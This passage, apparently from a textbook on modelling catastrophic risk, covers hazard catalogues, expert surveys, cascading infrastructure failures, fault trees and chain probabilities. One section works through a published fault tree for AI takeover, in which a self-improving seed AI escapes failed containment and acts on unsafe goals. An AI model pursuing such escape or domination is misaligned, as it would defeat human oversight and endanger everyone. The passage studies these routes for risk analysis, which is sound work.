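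The briefing also describes ten traits of hazards that escalate, such as exponential growth, an ability to overwhelm emergency services, and a tendency to erode trust between countries. Stauffer and colleagues identified these traits only after choosing the ten hazards.

Agreement among a few people is weak evidence. If only 55 percent of all specialists thought a hazard could escalate, five of them picked at random would still agree unanimously about one time in twenty, and with 302 hazards in the catalogue there are many chances for that to happen. The results also look uneven, because the final ten include algal blooms but not asteroids, although both are in the catalogue. The briefing defines a global catastrophe as one that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population or change humanity's future course, but the worst outcome it describes for algal blooms is "a major environmental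 crisis".

Respondents also noticed that climate change and AI were missing from the 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues suggest this is because each groups many hazards together or is still emerging. Both also make other hazards worse, so they fit badly into a catalogue with one entry per hazard. A survey limited to voting on the existing entries would have missed them.

The ten traits are more useful for finding hazards than for describing them. An analyst can take each trait in turn and ask what else has it, including technologies that have never hurt anyone. Asking "What could spread faster than emergency services can respond?" gets different answers from asking "What disasters should we worry about?" Recording every dropped hazard and the reason for dropping it also helps, because a hazard that is minor on its own may later matter as a link in a chain.

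### Starting events that involve AI

The catalogue for AI is much longer. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. The database sorts them into 24 subject areas, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that it also classifies them by how, when and why they occur. The second classification is better for finding gaps. For example, someone who has thought only about criminals misusing AI will see that their list contains no accidents.

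Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 areas. They used three rounds of the Delphi method in late 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then may revise their answers. The experts expected the most severe harm over the next five years from dangerous capabilities (such as skill at deception or weapons design), competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030. The estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 17 to 26. With practical safeguards, five areas stayed above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

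"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. An event can pass the financial threshold and still fall far short of extinction or collapse, as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005 with more than $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since "authoritarian lock-in" counts the same as a million deaths. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

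The five areas play different parts in a chain, and at most two or three of them are starting events. A cyberattack can be one. Competition between developers is better treated as a common cause, because it makes many kinds of accident more likely without being an accident itself. Concentration of power may already be close to an endpoint, and false information mostly makes other events harder to handle.

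Another approach is to collect whole routes to catastrophe and see where they begin. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, systematically reviews published routes from AI to existential catastrophe. It includes only documents that develop a causal mechanism or a way of classifying such mechanisms, and excludes those that merely cite other people's. A Russian-language news report, *95 сценариев экзистенциальных рисков, связанных с ИИ*, gives results for apparently the same review: 95 scenarios in eight families, from 58 works chosen out of 3,184 documents. The news report's breakdown accounts for only 64 of the 95, so its counts by type are unreliable. Even correct counts would measure how often researchers write about a scenario, which has little to do with how probable it is.

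### The assumptions register

Before drawing any arrows, the analyst should list the chain's assumptions in a register so that critics can find them. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions behind claims that AI threatens human existence. According to Human-IST's summary (2026), they examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold but often unsupported claims, including growth models that assume acceleration and speculative calculations of tipping points.

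| Assumption | What to write down | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of technical progress | Which ability improves, how fast, and what would stop it | Which starting events are possible by a given date |
| Number of capable actors | How many groups could cause the event now and in ten years | How often someone has the chance |
| Shared dependencies | Suppliers, software, power and staff that several steps rely on | Whether one failure can defeat several safeguards |
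| Safeguards | Each barrier, who operates it, and when they last tested it | Where the chain can stop |
| Time between events | Minutes, days or years for each link | Whether anyone can intervene |

At Fukushima, listing the basement switchgear under "shared dependencies" would have shown that a flood could make the air-cooled generators unusable.

### A growing number of dangerous actors

The second row of the register can matter more than the others put together. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, consider technologies that become cheaper every year, so that more and more groups can get hold of them. Suppose each of n groups has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year, by accident or on purpose, and the groups act independently. The chance of getting through T years safely is

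(1 − p)^(nT)

With 100 groups and a p of 1 in 100,000, the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent after about 105 years and 95 percent after about 3,000.

Now let the number of groups grow from n₀ and double every D years. In place of nT, the exponent is the total number of group-years:

N = n₀ × (2^(T/D) − 1) × D / ln 2

If the number of groups starts at the same 100 and doubles every two years, the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent after ten and a half years, 50 percent after 16 and 95 percent after 20. Making every group ten times safer delays these dates by less than seven years, because the number of groups grows tenfold in that time. Shovelain and Turchin's unfinished draft instead multiplies the number of groups at each date by the time elapsed, which overstates the risk, and some of its dates contradict one another. Its forecast of a "dangerous decade" that could begin in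 the 2020s is therefore much less useful than its explanation of how growth in the number of groups raises the risk.

The mechanism depends on p staying the same (or rising, as in the more pessimistic version) while n grows. If p halved every two years, because safeguards improved or newcomers were less dangerous than the pioneers, the extra groups would not raise the total risk, and the timetable would again be 3,000 years. Most people who buy laboratory equipment do not want to hurt anyone and lack the skill to do it by accident. The risk depends mainly on how fast access spreads compared with how fast controls improve, and a count of actors measures only the spread of access.

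Shovelain and Turchin also describe how the risk might limit itself. Smaller disasters are easier to cause than larger ones, so one may come first and stop the technology from spreading. They cite an estimate that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as probable as larger ones. If that ratio held for every group at every moment, the probability that the first disaster would be a smaller one would be between two-thirds and three-quarters.

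But stopping the growth would not remove the groups that already had the technology. In the example above there are 3,200 groups after ten years, with a combined risk of about 3 percent a year. If a disaster froze the number there, the cumulative risk would pass 10 percent again within four years. To lower the annual risk, the disaster would have to reduce the number of groups or make them safer. Shovelain and Turchin add that if the number of groups grows very quickly, many smaller disasters may strike before anyone can react to the first, and together do as much harm as one global catastrophe. Their example is the release of many viruses at once, none of which would be catastrophic alone.

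Their remedy is a worldwide system to license and monitor dangerous technology. They concede that the ways of creating one, such as a superintelligent AI or the dominance of a single country, carry serious risks. Such a system could permanently disempower humanity, so using it to prevent one chain of catastrophes might start another.

### Why some failures spread

Once a disaster has started, how far it spreads depends largely on how the affected systems fit together. Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) rests on two properties of systems, tight coupling and complexity. Tightly coupled systems have little slack. In complex systems, parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot see. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department does not need to be fixed immediately. Perrow classed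 nuclear plants as both tightly coupled and complex.

His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut, misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. A diagram of pipes and pumps would have omitted this link, which depended on how the operators interpreted the light.

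To find such links between whole industries, analysts often use a classification that Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly published in 2001. One infrastructure can depend on another physically, the way a pump needs electricity, or through information, the way a grid needs control signals. Two infrastructures can also be vulnerable together because they are in the same place. The last category, "logical" dependence, covers everything else, including laws, markets and human decisions.

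Mutual dependence can turn gradual damage into sudden collapse. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues showed this mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). Their example was the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which they say the loss of power stations disabled communications equipment, which caused more power failures. In their model of two networks, every node has a partner in the other network and works only if that partner works and the node belongs to the large connected part of its own network.

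Let f be the share of nodes left after the initial failure, W the share that still work at the end, and k the average number of links per node. For a single network with random links,

W = f × (1 − e^(−kW))

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the large connected part. When two networks depend on each other, the partner needs such a link as well, so the bracket appears twice:

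W = f × (1 − e^(−kW))²

With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes left after the initial failure | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a connected part until 25 percent of its nodes are left. The interdependent pair seems a little weaker at first, then fails completely as the share of nodes left drops from 62 to 61 percent. Testing the pair with small failures would give little warning of this. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few highly connected hubs, which withstand random failures unusually well on their own, do unusually badly when they depend on each other.

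Real infrastructure is less fragile than the model, which has no backup supplies or repair crews and in which every node fails if its one partner in the other network fails. Later in 2010, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin found that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the networks collapse gradually rather than suddenly. This is a good reason to let some telephone exchanges and control rooms run without the grid, even if most cannot.

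### A chain from a faulty AI system to failed coordination

Suppose power, water and telephone companies in several countries use the same AI system to balance loads and schedule repairs. The supplier releases an update with a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a long heat wave. The chain could continue through four links, each with a barrier that might stop it.

1. Every company installs the update within days, so the fault is everywhere before anyone notices it. The barrier is a staged release, in which a few companies run the update first. It may not help if they do so in a mild spring.
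2. In the heat wave, the system gives many grid operators bad instructions within the same few hours, and parts of the grid shut down. The barrier is staff who can recognize bad instructions and run the grid by hand.
3. Telephone and internet services lose power, which also slows the repair of the grid. The barrier is backup power that lasts longer than the blackout.
4. Governments disagree about what has happened. One suspects an attack and refuses to lend its spare equipment. The barrier is a set of emergency communications that need neither the grid nor the AI system, together with an agreement made in advance about sharing equipment.

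The first link has a close precedent that did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company then began to release such updates in stages.

The chain ends in a long blackout across several countries, which is far short of collapse. Irreversible collapse would require more links, through food, medicine and public order, as well as a lasting obstacle to recovery.

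### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* sets out what happens as each barrier holds or fails. The analyst starts with the initiating event, lists the barriers in the order in which events would test them, and draws two branches at each one. Four barriers could give 2⁴, or 16, paths. If the chain stops at the first barrier that holds, only five of them remain:

| Staged release | Manual control | Backup power for communications | Emergency coordination | Outcome |
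|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | | | | A few companies see errors and the supplier withdraws the update |
| fails | holds | | | Many companies run their systems by hand for a while |
| fails | fails | holds | | Widespread blackout, but telephones work |
| fails | fails | fails | holds | Power and telephones fail, and governments repair them together |
| fails | fails | fails | fails | Long blackout with no coordinated response |

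The empty cells are assumptions. In the third row, the telephones work, but governments could still blame one another and withhold equipment. An analyst who thinks this is likely should put that branch back, which makes six paths.

A *fault tree* works backward from the outcome, which is placed at the top and called the top event. Below it are the failures that could produce it, joined by gates. An AND gate means all the failures below it must happen, while an OR gate means any one is enough. The analyst keeps breaking each failure into its causes until there is no reason to go further.

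Take the last row of the table as the top event, T. It needs both a long loss of power and a failure to coordinate, so these meet at an AND gate. Five basic failures are enough for a small tree:

- S: the AI fault reaches every company
- M: staff cannot run the grid by hand
- N: a severe solar storm damages the grid
- B: backup power for communications runs out
- D: governments distrust one another's information

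The power fails if S and M happen together, or if N does. Coordination fails if either B or D happens. With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, the whole tree is

T = (S·M + N) · (B + D)

and multiplying out the brackets gives

T = S·M·B + S·M·D + N·B + N·D

Each term is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of failures that causes the top event but would not if any one of them were absent. The combination S·M·B·D also causes the blackout, but it is not minimal because B or D could be removed. The solar storm, which was not in the original chain, needs only one more failure to cause the blackout. Working backward from the outcome is therefore another way to find starting events that nobody had listed.

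Minimal cut sets also expose shared dependencies. Suppose the staff who run the grid by hand rely on screens that get their data from the AI system, and that the same system controls the backup batteries. Now S causes both M and B. The first term shrinks to S alone, the second is redundant because it contains S, and the tree becomes

T = S + N·B + N·D

One software fault can now cause the whole disaster, but an analyst who left out those two dependencies would have reported that no single failure could.

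Engineers often combine the two diagrams, using an event tree for the sequence and a small fault tree to explain how each barrier could fail. Once the structure is right, they can put probabilities on the branches.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies fault trees to AI. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, essentially Good's ultraintelligent machine. The catastrophe occurs only if the superintelligence both gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and acts unsafely.

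Each of these needs three conditions. The first requires that such a machine is possible, that someone builds a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and that containment fails. The second requires that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, that the AI does not make its own goals safe, and that nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

At this level there is one minimal cut set with six members, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. But the six conditions are more likely to occur together if they share causes. For example, a developer racing against its competitors might neglect both containment and safe goals. Competitive dynamics were near the top of the Delphi panel's list.

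Lower down, the OR gates add many routes. Barrett and Baum give six ways to build a seed AI. One is an AI with a special talent for coding and AI research but below human level in most other respects, which sounds much like some recent systems. They also give six kinds of takeoff (fast or slow, each through more hardware, better hardware or better software) and two ways for containment of the finished superintelligence to fail. That makes 72 combinations before considering the AI's goals.

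The count assumes that the AI must both take off and escape. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either limits on takeoff or containment of the superintelligence fails, but their next sentence requires both to fail. The second version must be right, since if the AI never takes off, there is no superintelligence to contain. If each safeguard independently failed one time in ten, the failure rate would be 19 percent under the first version and 1 percent under the second. Elsewhere they mark two gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows how the various measures for making AI goals safe combine, and a diagram without such marks may hide that uncertainty.

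The tree has no probabilities, but it includes possible interventions. Boards that review risky research, for example, have a separate arrow to each type of seed AI, because a board might find it easier to stop a large dedicated project than an AI that emerges from existing networks.

The choice of endpoint also changes the tree. For their model, Barrett and Baum assume that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. Someone who takes that loss as the top event can remove the branch about unsafe actions, which reduces the number of conditions required from six to three.

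More recent work tends to follow several dangers separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six dangers, including cyberattacks and sudden and gradual loss of control, and traces each step by step from the hazard to the harm. It also compares them on seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm. Analysts can match safeguards to separate paths more easily than to one large tree, but they then have to check whether two paths rely on the same safeguard.

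### Where trees go wrong

The blackout chain contains a loop that the tree above left out. A power failure disables communications, and without communications engineers struggle to restore the power. Let P mean that the power is out and C that communications are out, while X and Y are outside causes of each. Then

P = X + C

C = Y + P

If neither X nor Y happens, these equations have two solutions. Either both systems work, or both are out and each keeps the other from recovering. Which solution is correct depends on what happened earlier, but an ordinary fault tree doesn't represent time. Nuclear analysts run into the same problem when a diesel generator needs cooling water from a pump that the generator powers. They usually cut the loop by hand, which means assuming the result that the analysis was meant to produce.

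An analyst can instead unroll the loop, with separate entries for power on the first day, communications on the second and so on. The diagram then grows fast, since four barriers tested in each of five rounds give up to 2²⁰ paths, or more than a million.

Trees also show whether something happens, but not to what degree. In the loop where AI speeds up AI research, the outcome depends on whether r is above 1, but an arrow from "better AI" to "faster research" looks the same whether r is 1.1 or 0.9.

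A standard AND gate also ignores the order of events. Order matters in Shovelain and Turchin's model, where a small disaster may prevent a large one if it comes first, but not if it comes second. Engineers have developed "dynamic" fault trees with gates that account for order, but these require much harder calculations.

Bayesian networks solve only part of this problem. They can represent influences of different strengths, but they do not allow loops either, unless the analyst unrolls the loops into successive time steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists recent work that applies these networks to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Trees work best for the parts of a chain that run in one direction, such as the hours between a bad update and a blackout. For developments that keep influencing one another over years, analysts need methods that allow loops from the start,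 such as cross-impact balance.

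## Estimating the probability of a whole chain

An event tree like the one for the blackout gives an estimate of risk once every branch has a probability. Each probability has to answer the same question: how likely is this step if all the earlier steps have already happened? For three steps A, B and C,

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole chain as the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The rule is exact whether or not the steps are independent. For example, backup batteries might fail on one ordinary day in a hundred, but on one day in three during a heat wave when the grid has been down since the day before. If the chain includes the heat wave and the outage, the product should use the one-in-three figure.

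### Five steps and a common cause

Suppose a major update from the supplier leads to the blackout only if five steps occur: the update contains a hidden fault, it reaches every company at once, staff cannot run the grid by hand, backup power for communications runs out, and governments fail to coordinate. If each step has an invented probability of 30 percent and the steps are independent, the whole chain has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, which is about one update in 400.

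Now add a common cause. There is a 20 percent chance that oversight is weak everywhere, so that nobody checks the supplier's tests, the staff's training or the age of the batteries. Under weak oversight each step has a probability of 70 percent, and otherwise 20 percent. The average for each step is still 30 percent, because 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. But the probability of the chain is now

0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8 × 0.2⁵ = 0.034

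or about 3.4 percent, 14 times the earlier figure. An analyst who checked each step separately against past records would find 30 percent in both cases and could not tell them apart.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps, if independent | Probability given the earlier steps, with the common cause | Chance that oversight is weak, once this step has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | 30% | 30% | 47% |
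| Fault reaches every company | 30% | 43% | 75% |
| No manual control | 30% | 58% | 91% |
| Backup power runs out | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| No coordination | 30% | 69% | 99% |
| Whole chain | 0.24% | 3.4% | |

Each failure is evidence that oversight is weak, so it raises the estimated probability of the next failure. Because weak oversight accounts for 99 percent of the chain's probability, eliminating it would make the chain about a hundred times less likely. Halving the probability of any single step would only halve the probability of the chain.

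Most current models of AI risk assume independence, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that assumption rarely justified. The abilities of AI systems tend to improve together, so a system that helps an attacker with one step probably helps with the next. An early failure can also make later steps less likely by putting everyone on guard. Modeling these dependencies takes work, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten quantities have 45.

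Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a safety measure can reduce the total risk and still make recovery from a catastrophe look less likely, so analysts need to be careful when comparing conditional probabilities before and after the measure. Suppose mild catastrophes have an 8 percent chance of happening and a 99 percent chance of recovery, while severe ones have a 2 percent chance of happening and a 75 percent chance of recovery. The risk of permanent loss is 0.58 percent, and the chance of recovering from a catastrophe is 94 percent. A measure that prevents half of the mild catastrophes lowers the risk of permanent loss to 0.54 percent, but the chance of recovery also falls, to 91 percent, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes are severe.

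### Adding up over time

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe means little unless it states the period it covers. Models of catastrophe often use a hazard rate, the chance per month that the event happens if it has not happened yet. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains, adding up the monthly hazards gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month gives an H of 0.12 for a year and a probability of about 11 percent.

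The effect of a common cause over many years depends on how long the cause lasts. Suppose the supplier issues two major updates a year for ten years. If the state of oversight varies independently from one update to the next, the chance of at least one complete chain is about 50 percent. If oversight stays either weak or good for the whole decade, the chance is about 20 percent, because a complete chain is almost certain under weak oversight and very unlikely under good oversight. An analyst who multiplied 3.4 percent by the number of updates would miss this difference.

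### Alternative routes

Some steps can happen in more than one way. If any of three independent routes is enough, the step fails to happen only when all three fail:

P(step) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If a step can happen through any of three independent routes, each with a 30 percent chance, its probability is 66 percent. In a chain of five independent steps that each have a 30 percent chance, giving two of the steps three such routes raises the probability of the whole chain from 0.24 to 1.2 percent.

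Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves. Their model of biological misuse has six stages, two of which have several interchangeable routes. Someone who fails on one route could take another, so multiplying one number per stage gives only a lower bound. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how interchangeable the routes are, and that this may depend on the attacker's skill.

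A chain's probability can rise most through its least likely stages. Raising a stage from 90 to 100 percent increases the chain's probability by a ninth, but raising one from 5 to 50 percent increases it tenfold. Anterola and colleagues argue that AI that only supplies information may add little to this probability while the practical stages remain hard. They expect this protection to weaken as laboratory work becomes automated.

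An attacker who picks one route may lose the chance to try the others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) has a separate rule for such cases, under which three routes that each have a 30 percent chance of success give the step a 30 percent chance. A common cause makes it more likely that *all* of several events happen but less likely that *at least one* does, so routes that share a cause also raise the step's probability less than independent ones. With the oversight figures used above, three such routes give 59 percent instead of 66.

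The second effect matters for long lists of dangers. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues estimated that 18 kinds of AI risk each had a 10 percent or greater chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, with one at 21.5 percent. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 87 percent or more. If they overlapped almost completely, it could be as low as about 22 percent. We can't tell from the list alone which figure is closer.

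Routes that nobody has listed also add to the probability. Statisticians can include a "leak" term, the chance that a step happens through some cause missing from the model, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Several experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concluded that many current models in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can help compare safety measures or find the main routes to harm, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

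### The branching ratio

A failure can also cause several others at once. The *branching ratio*, R, is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure causes R more on average, these cause R², and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events.

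| Branching ratio | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Chance that the cascade never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 0% |
| 1.2 | no limit | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | no limit | 14% | 80% |

Small changes in R matter most near 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.65 adds less than one failure to the expected total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 15. Cascades also vary widely in size. When R is 0.95, nearly four in ten initial failures cause nothing further, and a few very large cascades raise the average to 20. A system with a long record of minor incidents may therefore be close to runaway. Even when R is 1.2, more than two-thirds of cascades die out by chance while they are still small.

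If past incidents involved four failures on average, R would be about 0.75. This estimate is reliable only if the record includes failures that triggered no others, which people often do not report. Leaving them out overstates both the average incident size and R.

No real cascade continues forever, because eventually nothing is left to break. R also changes during a cascade. Repairs lower it, and overloading raises it as the remaining parts take on more work. A single measured value of R therefore describes the early part of a cascade much better than the end.

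### Four methods compared

An analyst has to estimate the probabilities before combining them with these rules. Researchers have proposed several procedures that cover both steps and suit different amounts of evidence.

| Method | Inputs | Procedure | Output | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario-based estimation | Incident records, AI test scores, expert judgment | Split a scenario into frequency, steps and harm, estimate each with and without AI, then simulate | A range for yearly harm from that scenario | Known kinds of harm that AI makes easier or more frequent |
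| Bayesian network | Similar evidence, plus a diagram of causes | Give each event probabilities that depend on its causes, and update them | The probability of crossing a stated threshold | Shared causes and evidence that keeps arriving |
| Banded risk assessment | What an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to | Trace paths to harm and place each in broad bands of likelihood and severity | A report card of risk levels with written reasons | Wide screening of new systems with little data |
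| Dark speculation | Detailed stories of imagined catastrophes | Writers invent events, insurers estimate their likelihood and cost, and both repeat | A range of losses that includes events without precedent | Dangers that nobody has yet listed |

Murray and colleagues developed the scenario-based method by studying AI-assisted cyberattacks. They combine types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios and keep a small representative set. For each one, they first assume a world without AI and estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts then judge how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Finally, a *Monte Carlo simulation* draws a random value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats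 this many times.

The method needs a baseline, so it works best for harms that already happen without AI. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, and these include many of the chains that could end in collapse. They also warn that it probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. The method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people, and doubling both would quadruple the harm.

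A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of causes and effects in which every event has a probability for each combination of its direct causes. The oversight example is a small network, with arrows from one cause, weak oversight, to five steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes larger networks for judging when an AI system makes cyber risk intolerable, with AI-assisted phishing as its case study. The main advantage of these networks is that new evidence about one event changes the estimates for the rest. In the oversight example, seeing the first two steps happen raises the probability of weak oversight from 20 to 75 percent and that of the third step from 30 to 58 percent, so a regulator could act before the third step happens.

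Networks become harder to quantify as they grow. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate probabilities, and few experts could give even a tenth of them with any confidence. For this reason, Murray and colleagues, who also use a network to combine their steps, keep it simple.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think assessors shouldn't aim for exact probabilities when a danger has little or no history. They adapt the nuclear industry's methods but ask only for broad bands, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe a scale of nine likelihood levels and another of six severity levels, with global catastrophe as the most severe. Assessors record their assumptions with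 each estimate so that later readers can see which ones turned out to be wrong.

Bands reflect ignorance more accurately, but they become very wide for long chains. If each of five steps has a band spanning a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere within a factor of 100,000. If the errors are independent, the product will usually fall within a range of about a factor of 100, which may still be too wide to base a decision on.

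None of these methods covers an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Its procedure aims to move events from the third group into the second. There is a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where the government describes an invented attack to insurers, including the date, street corner and wind direction, and asks how much they would have to pay.

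Carpenter and colleagues compare their procedure with a simple alternative that estimates risk only from events that have already happened. The alternative gives any new kind of catastrophe a probability of zero. Yet a catastrophe with a 1 percent chance each year has a 61 percent chance of not happening in 50 years, so 50 years without one is weak evidence of safety. They show mathematically that speculation can improve on the alternative, provided the insurers' estimates are reasonably good. They recommend that the people who invent the events work independently of those who estimate their risk. This is sensible because adding detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes it less probable.

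Using several methods on the same problem is better than searching for the perfect one. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop largely agreed on this and compared it to weather forecasting, which combines several models. Even if two models give estimates of yearly damage that differ tenfold, their results may be enough to choose among three safety measures if the same measure helps most in both.

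### Asking experts

All four methods rely on expert judgment where records are lacking. *Expert elicitation* collects these judgments in a structured way, with rules meant to limit overconfidence and the overweighting of recent or vivid events. Murray and colleagues use a version of the Delphi method called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which experts discuss their answers before revising them. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two extremes.

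The questions have to be specific. A typical one asks how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malicious software if a named programming problem were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. A complete risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. As a check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve estimates before asking a cybersecurity expert to review them, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

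The order in which analysts combine experts' answers can change the result as much as a common cause does. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a probability of 50 percent and another gives each 10 percent. Averaging their estimates at each step gives 30 percent per step and 0.24 percent for the chain. Calculating the chain's probability separately for each expert gives 3.1 percent and 0.001 percent, which average to 1.6 percent. The second method is better because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others for the same reason. Murray and colleagues do something similar by taking all the values in each round of their simulation from a single expert.

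Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40 and 60 percent for nearly the same question among the audience of an event at Harvard University. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, so a published probability should always come with a description of who gave it.

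Some researchers now ask AI systems instead, since they are cheap and can answer many questions. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90 percent of language models' answers to the survey question fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of human researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they learn from much of the same text and may share its errors. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts closely matched one of two groups of human experts. Relying on AI systems to estimate the danger they pose is also an obvious problem.

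### Reporting ranges and sensitivity

A survey average can look precise even when the individual answers vary widely. The AI researchers' mean answer was 16.2 percent, and because so many of them responded, the 95 percent confidence interval for that mean is only about 15 to 17 percent. That interval measures how well the survey captured the average opinion, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk itself. Even without the most extreme answers, the researchers' estimates of that risk differed by as much as 70 percentage points. A good report gives both ranges and explains what each one measures.

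Touzet and colleagues recommend a scale from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell for deciding how much to report. At the lowest level, an analyst only names the hazard. Higher levels add a worst case, a plausible upper limit and then a single best estimate. At the highest level, the analyst gives a set of curves, one for each expert or source, showing the probability of every amount of harm. The distance between the curves shows how much the sources disagree.

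Readers also need to know which assumptions produce the result. *Sensitivity analysis* changes the inputs and records how far the answer moves. In the blackout example, with one input changed at a time, it gives:

| Input | Range tested | Probability of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of weak oversight | 10% to 30% | 1.7% to 5.1% |
| Probability of each step under weak oversight | 60% to 80% | 1.6% to 6.6% |
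| Probability of each step otherwise | 10% to 30% | 3.4% to 3.6% |

The last input, how well the safeguards work under good oversight, hardly affects the result, so more research on it would be a waste of money. The estimate is 0.8 percent with all three inputs at their lowest values and 10 percent with all three at their highest. "Roughly 1 to 10 percent, depending mostly on oversight" is a better summary than "3.4 percent".

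### The objection of false precision

Many people object, with some reason, that such calculations only make guesses look scientific. Touzet and colleagues warn of "quantitative bias", which is giving a number too much weight because it seems precise. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop doubted that more detailed models help when data are poor, since each extra step is another guess. No one can check an estimate for a global catastrophe against a record of past ones.

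The usual reply is that people who avoid numbers make the same assumptions without showing them. Someone who calls the blackout "very unlikely" could mean 0.24 percent or 3.4 percent, and a reader could not tell whether they had considered a common cause. Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues note that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to test, whereas a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is wrong if damage stays flat.

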